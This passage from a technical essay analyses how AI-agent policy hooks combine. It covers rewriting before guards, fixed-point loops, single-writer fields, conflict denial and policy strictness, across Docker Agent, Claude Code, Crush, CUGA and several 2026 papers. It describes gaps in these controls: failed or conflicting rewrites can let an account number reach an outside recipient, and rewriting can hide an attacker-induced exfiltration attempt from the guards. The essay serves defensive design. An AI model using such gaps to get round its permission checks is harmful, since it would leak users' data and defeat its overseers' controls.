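In the second row, the purchase appears to cost only 50 when the system checks the budget, so the system doesn't reduce it. The system then corrects the cost without checking the budget again, and the purchase exceeds the budget by 40. An independent review of the study tested 200 more combinations of values and found that the sequence of the steps mattered in 144 of them. These tests used a model rather than real purchases, so the share is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

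Some rewrites combine well. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a data owner and an agent can each have a policy that filters records, and a record remains only if both policies keep it. The filters can run in any order, and running one twice changes nothing. Masking works the same way if each rule only marks text for removal and the system removes all marked text at the end. Problems arise when a rewrite adds or replaces something that another rule depends on, as rule 2 does with the address.

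### Rewriting before deciding

Docker Agent handles this in two phases. Rewriting hooks run first, one after another, and each receives the previous hook's output. The guards then run in parallel on the final arguments and can allow, ask or deny, but can't change anything.

For the email, rules 1 and 2 would be rewriting hooks and rules 3 and 4 would be guards. The user would get a prompt regardless of the order of the hooks within each phase. If the rewrites did conflict, the configuration order would make the result predictable, though not necessarily correct. Someone would still have to put the cost correction before the budget reduction.

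A failed rewrite is a bigger risk. By default, Docker Agent warns about the failure and continues without the edit. If the masking script crashes, rule 4 finds the number and denies the email. If the alias script crashes, rule 3 finds only "accounts" and doesn't ask, so the mail server may then deliver the email to the bookkeeper. Setting `on_error: block` on the alias script would prevent this, as would writing rule 3 to ask about every recipient it can't identify as internal.

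Rewriting first also hides what the agent originally tried to do. If an attacker has persuaded the agent to send out account numbers, the guards check only harmless masked emails. A company that wants to catch such attempts should log or block them during the rewriting phase.

Older Docker Agent hooks can still rewrite a call after the guards have run. Docker Agent then runs the guards again on the changed call, and if a guard now returns `ask`, the user must give a new approval. It doesn't rerun the rewriting hooks, so nothing would mask an account number that an old hook inserted, but rule 4 would deny the call.

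*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about late changes. Its specification, EBL-Core, permits a decision on an action only once all its parameters are final, which presumably rules out an unexpanded alias. Any later change relevant to the decision requires a denial or a new decision, much as Claude Code's auto mode can require a new review of changed input. An approved action can receive a permission that works only once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. The test used a small reference program for financial transfers, so it shows that the rule can be implemented, but not how well it works in production.

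### Repeating until nothing changes

A system could also rerun its rules after every rewrite and act on their decisions only once the call stops changing. For the four-rule email, this gives a prompt whatever order the rules run in. It would also fix the purchasing example, because the second budget check would use the correct cost.

But the rules may never settle. Suppose the company has only these two:

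```text
Rule A: if the address is outside the company,
        send the email to "accounts" instead
Rule B: if the recipient is an alias,
        replace it with the full address

accounts → books@partner.example → accounts → ...
```

Whoever wrote rule A thought that "accounts" was an internal mailbox. Each rule settles after one step when it runs alone, but together they switch the recipient back and forth forever. A single rule can also never settle, for example a hook that adds a legal notice to an email each time it runs.

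Repeated rewriting is certain to end if every rewrite makes measurable progress and none undoes it, as when each masking pass leaves fewer account numbers visible. Without that guarantee, the system needs a limit on the number of rounds and should deny the call when it reaches the limit. Even if rewriting always ends, applying the rules in a different order may produce a different call.

None of the systems in the table clearly documents a full loop of this kind. AgentSpec's informal description comes closest, but its formal definition omits the repetition. Docker Agent repeats only the guards and permission rules. With Microsoft's toolkit, the host's developer could write the loop.

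### Letting only one rule write each field

Two rules can't overwrite each other's changes if only one of them may edit each argument. Anthropic recommends a stricter limit for Claude Code, with only one hook rewriting each tool's input. *halter-hooks* applies a similar limit after the hooks run. If several return new arguments, it keeps the earliest version and also returns a list of conflicts. But it treats all the arguments as a single field, so it can discard one rule's change to the address because another rule masked the body.

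Crush's merging keeps both edits to the email, but only because they change different top-level arguments. Suppose the email tool put the recipient and text together in one argument:

```text
send_email(message = {to: "accounts", body: "..."})
```

The masking hook returns an entirely new `message` with the number removed. The alias hook works from the original call, so it returns another `message` with the new address and the unmasked number. If the alias hook comes later in the configuration, its `message` replaces the masked one. A separate hook that checks for visible numbers would still deny the call, but without that hook the account number could go to the bookkeeper. Docker Agent also replaces nested objects whole, but its alias hook would receive the masked text and could include it in the new `message`.

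Even if each field has only one writer, a rule may still check an outdated version of the call. Crush runs all hooks on the original input, so a hook that looks for outside addresses finds only "accounts". Limiting each field to one writer therefore works best with a separate rewriting phase.

### Treating a conflict as a denial

Denying a call when rewrites conflict is simple and doesn't depend on the order of the rewrites. Microsoft's tutorial policy does this by accident when its two rules return different verdicts. *SARC* instead requires the company to declare before deployment which constraint takes precedence. If the company hasn't done so, the system escalates the conflict. *SARC* doesn't allow a language model to settle the conflict at runtime because nobody could properly audit the result.

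Conflicts are hard to define. If any two edits to the same argument count as a conflict, a rule that masks numbers and a rule that adds a legal notice would together block many ordinary emails. A more precise test would apply the edits in every order and deny the call only if the results differ, but the number of orders grows quickly, from two with two rewriting rules to 120 with five.

This test would catch the purchasing problem but not the four-rule email, because the email's two rewrites produce the same text in either order. A company that treats conflicts as denials therefore still has to base its decisions on the final call. Of the four remedies, a separate rewriting phase is probably the best place to start because it removes the outdated checks. The other remedies can handle conflicts within that phase.

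### Exclusive and cumulative outcomes

The system has to choose one of allow, ask and deny for each call, so these outcomes are *exclusive*. Log entries, warnings and instructions to the model are *cumulative*, since several can apply to the same call.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes CUGA, an open-source IBM agent that combines matching policies in two ways, depending on their type. Tool Guide policies add instructions to a tool's description, and all matching policies apply. Tool Approval policies pause the agent until someone approves the call, and if several match, only the one with the highest priority applies. For an email containing customer data, the agent could receive guidance from both the sales team and the privacy team. But if the finance and privacy teams had each written an approval policy for that email, only one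 would take effect.

Shlomov and colleagues note that CUGA can also be configured to approve calls automatically. If that setting belongs to individual policies, a high-priority policy with automatic approval would override a lower-priority one that required a person's approval, which could cause a serious gap. Under a strictness order, the requirement for a person's approval would take precedence.

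Approval is also only partly exclusive. The email either waits or it doesn't, but two people may both have to approve it. Taking the maximum of allow, ask and deny doesn't record who must approve. A system could collect the approvers from every matching rule, but that wouldn't determine whether one approval is enough or all are required. *SARC* requires the company to declare this in advance and escalates any case the declaration doesn't cover.

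CUGA's Intent Guards are policies that end the run before the agent starts work on a forbidden request. If several match the request by meaning, a language model chooses the most appropriate one. *SARC*'s rule would forbid this, but the choice probably affects only the explanation, because every guard ends the run.

The evaluation suggests that cumulative guidance can help. On 26 business tasks with the model GPT-OSS-120B, CUGA's success rate rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. The increase from two policies to five amounts to fewer than two extra tasks. Some policies addressed faults in the benchmark's tools, such as endpoints that returned errors, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The experiment didn't test conflicting approvals.

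Claude Code and Crush both keep every hook's notes for the model, although Claude Code keeps only one set of changed arguments. Crush joins the notes in configuration order, which is predictable but doesn't resolve contradictions. If one hook adds "copy in the finance team" and another adds "send this to nobody else", the model receives both.

Collecting cumulative outcomes also requires the system to run every relevant rule. In XACML's four-rule example, stopping at the first denial lost an alert. Claude Code, Crush and Docker Agent all let the remaining hooks finish after one denies the call. The system in *If Agents Were Angels* gathers annotations from every policy that permits a call, not just the one it displays as the reason. Microsoft moved away from cumulative outcomes when it replaced redaction effects with the exclusive `transform` verdict.

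### Is this policy stricter than that one?

A company may want to check that a team's policy is at least as strict as the company-wide one. When the only outcomes are allow and deny, policy A is at least as strict as policy B if B allows every call that A allows. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, orders its policies this way. Some policies can't be ranked against each other, such as one that blocks only emails and one that blocks only payments. But combining them with *Tether*'s "require" operation, which allows a call only if both policies do, always gives a policy at least as strict as each.

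The definition still works with *ask* added. A is at least as strict as B if A's outcome ranks at least as high as B's for every call. But more pairs can't be ranked. For example, if A asks about every email while B denies emails with account numbers and allows the rest, B is stricter on emails with account numbers and A is stricter on the others.

A policy that prompts the user about every call is formally stricter than one that prompts only about risky calls, but it may let more harm through in practice because people catch fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts.

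Rewriting makes outcomes even harder to compare. Masking an account number in an email reveals less than sending the original, but it also sends an email that the user might have rejected if asked, so neither masking nor asking is stricter in every respect. Two masking policies can be compared if one hides everything the other does, but there is no obvious way to rank a policy that masks the number against one that changes the recipient.

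Microsoft's May 2026 draft for its Agent OS engine avoids these problems by comparing policies field by field. To count as stricter, a policy must have limits at least as tight on things like tokens, tool calls and running time, and at least one field must be strictly tighter. It must also require human approval if the other policy does. But for blocked text patterns, the test compares only how many there are, so a policy that blocks two harmless words can count as stricter than one that blocks account numbers.

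The test also leaves out the list of allowed tools. Suppose policy A permits every tool and at most 4,000 tokens, while policy B permits only a file reader and at most 4,096 tokens. If their other settings match, the draft classifies A as stricter, even though only A lets the agent send email. The test is therefore not a reliable way for a company to decide whether a team may replace its policy.

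Combining policies so that they can only become stricter may be easier than comparing them afterwards. In EBL-Core, a team's policy can add requirements for evidence, such as proof of a contract, but it can't remove or weaken those in the root policy. The system approves an action only if both policies permit it and valid evidence meets every requirement. In *If Agents Were Angels*, an agent's policy can similarly narrow what the data owner permits but can't widen it.

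Rewriting can also undermine this guarantee. A company with only rules 3 and 4 would deny the email to "accounts" because the account number is visible. If a team adds rule 1 and it runs first, rule 4 no longer applies, and the masked email goes out. Adding a rule has made the system permit more, even though nobody changed the ban.

The ban still serves its purpose, because no visible account number leaves the company. When policies rewrite calls, it is more useful to check specific claims like this one than overall strictness. A team can test such a claim on the final version of each call without deciding whether masking is stricter than asking.
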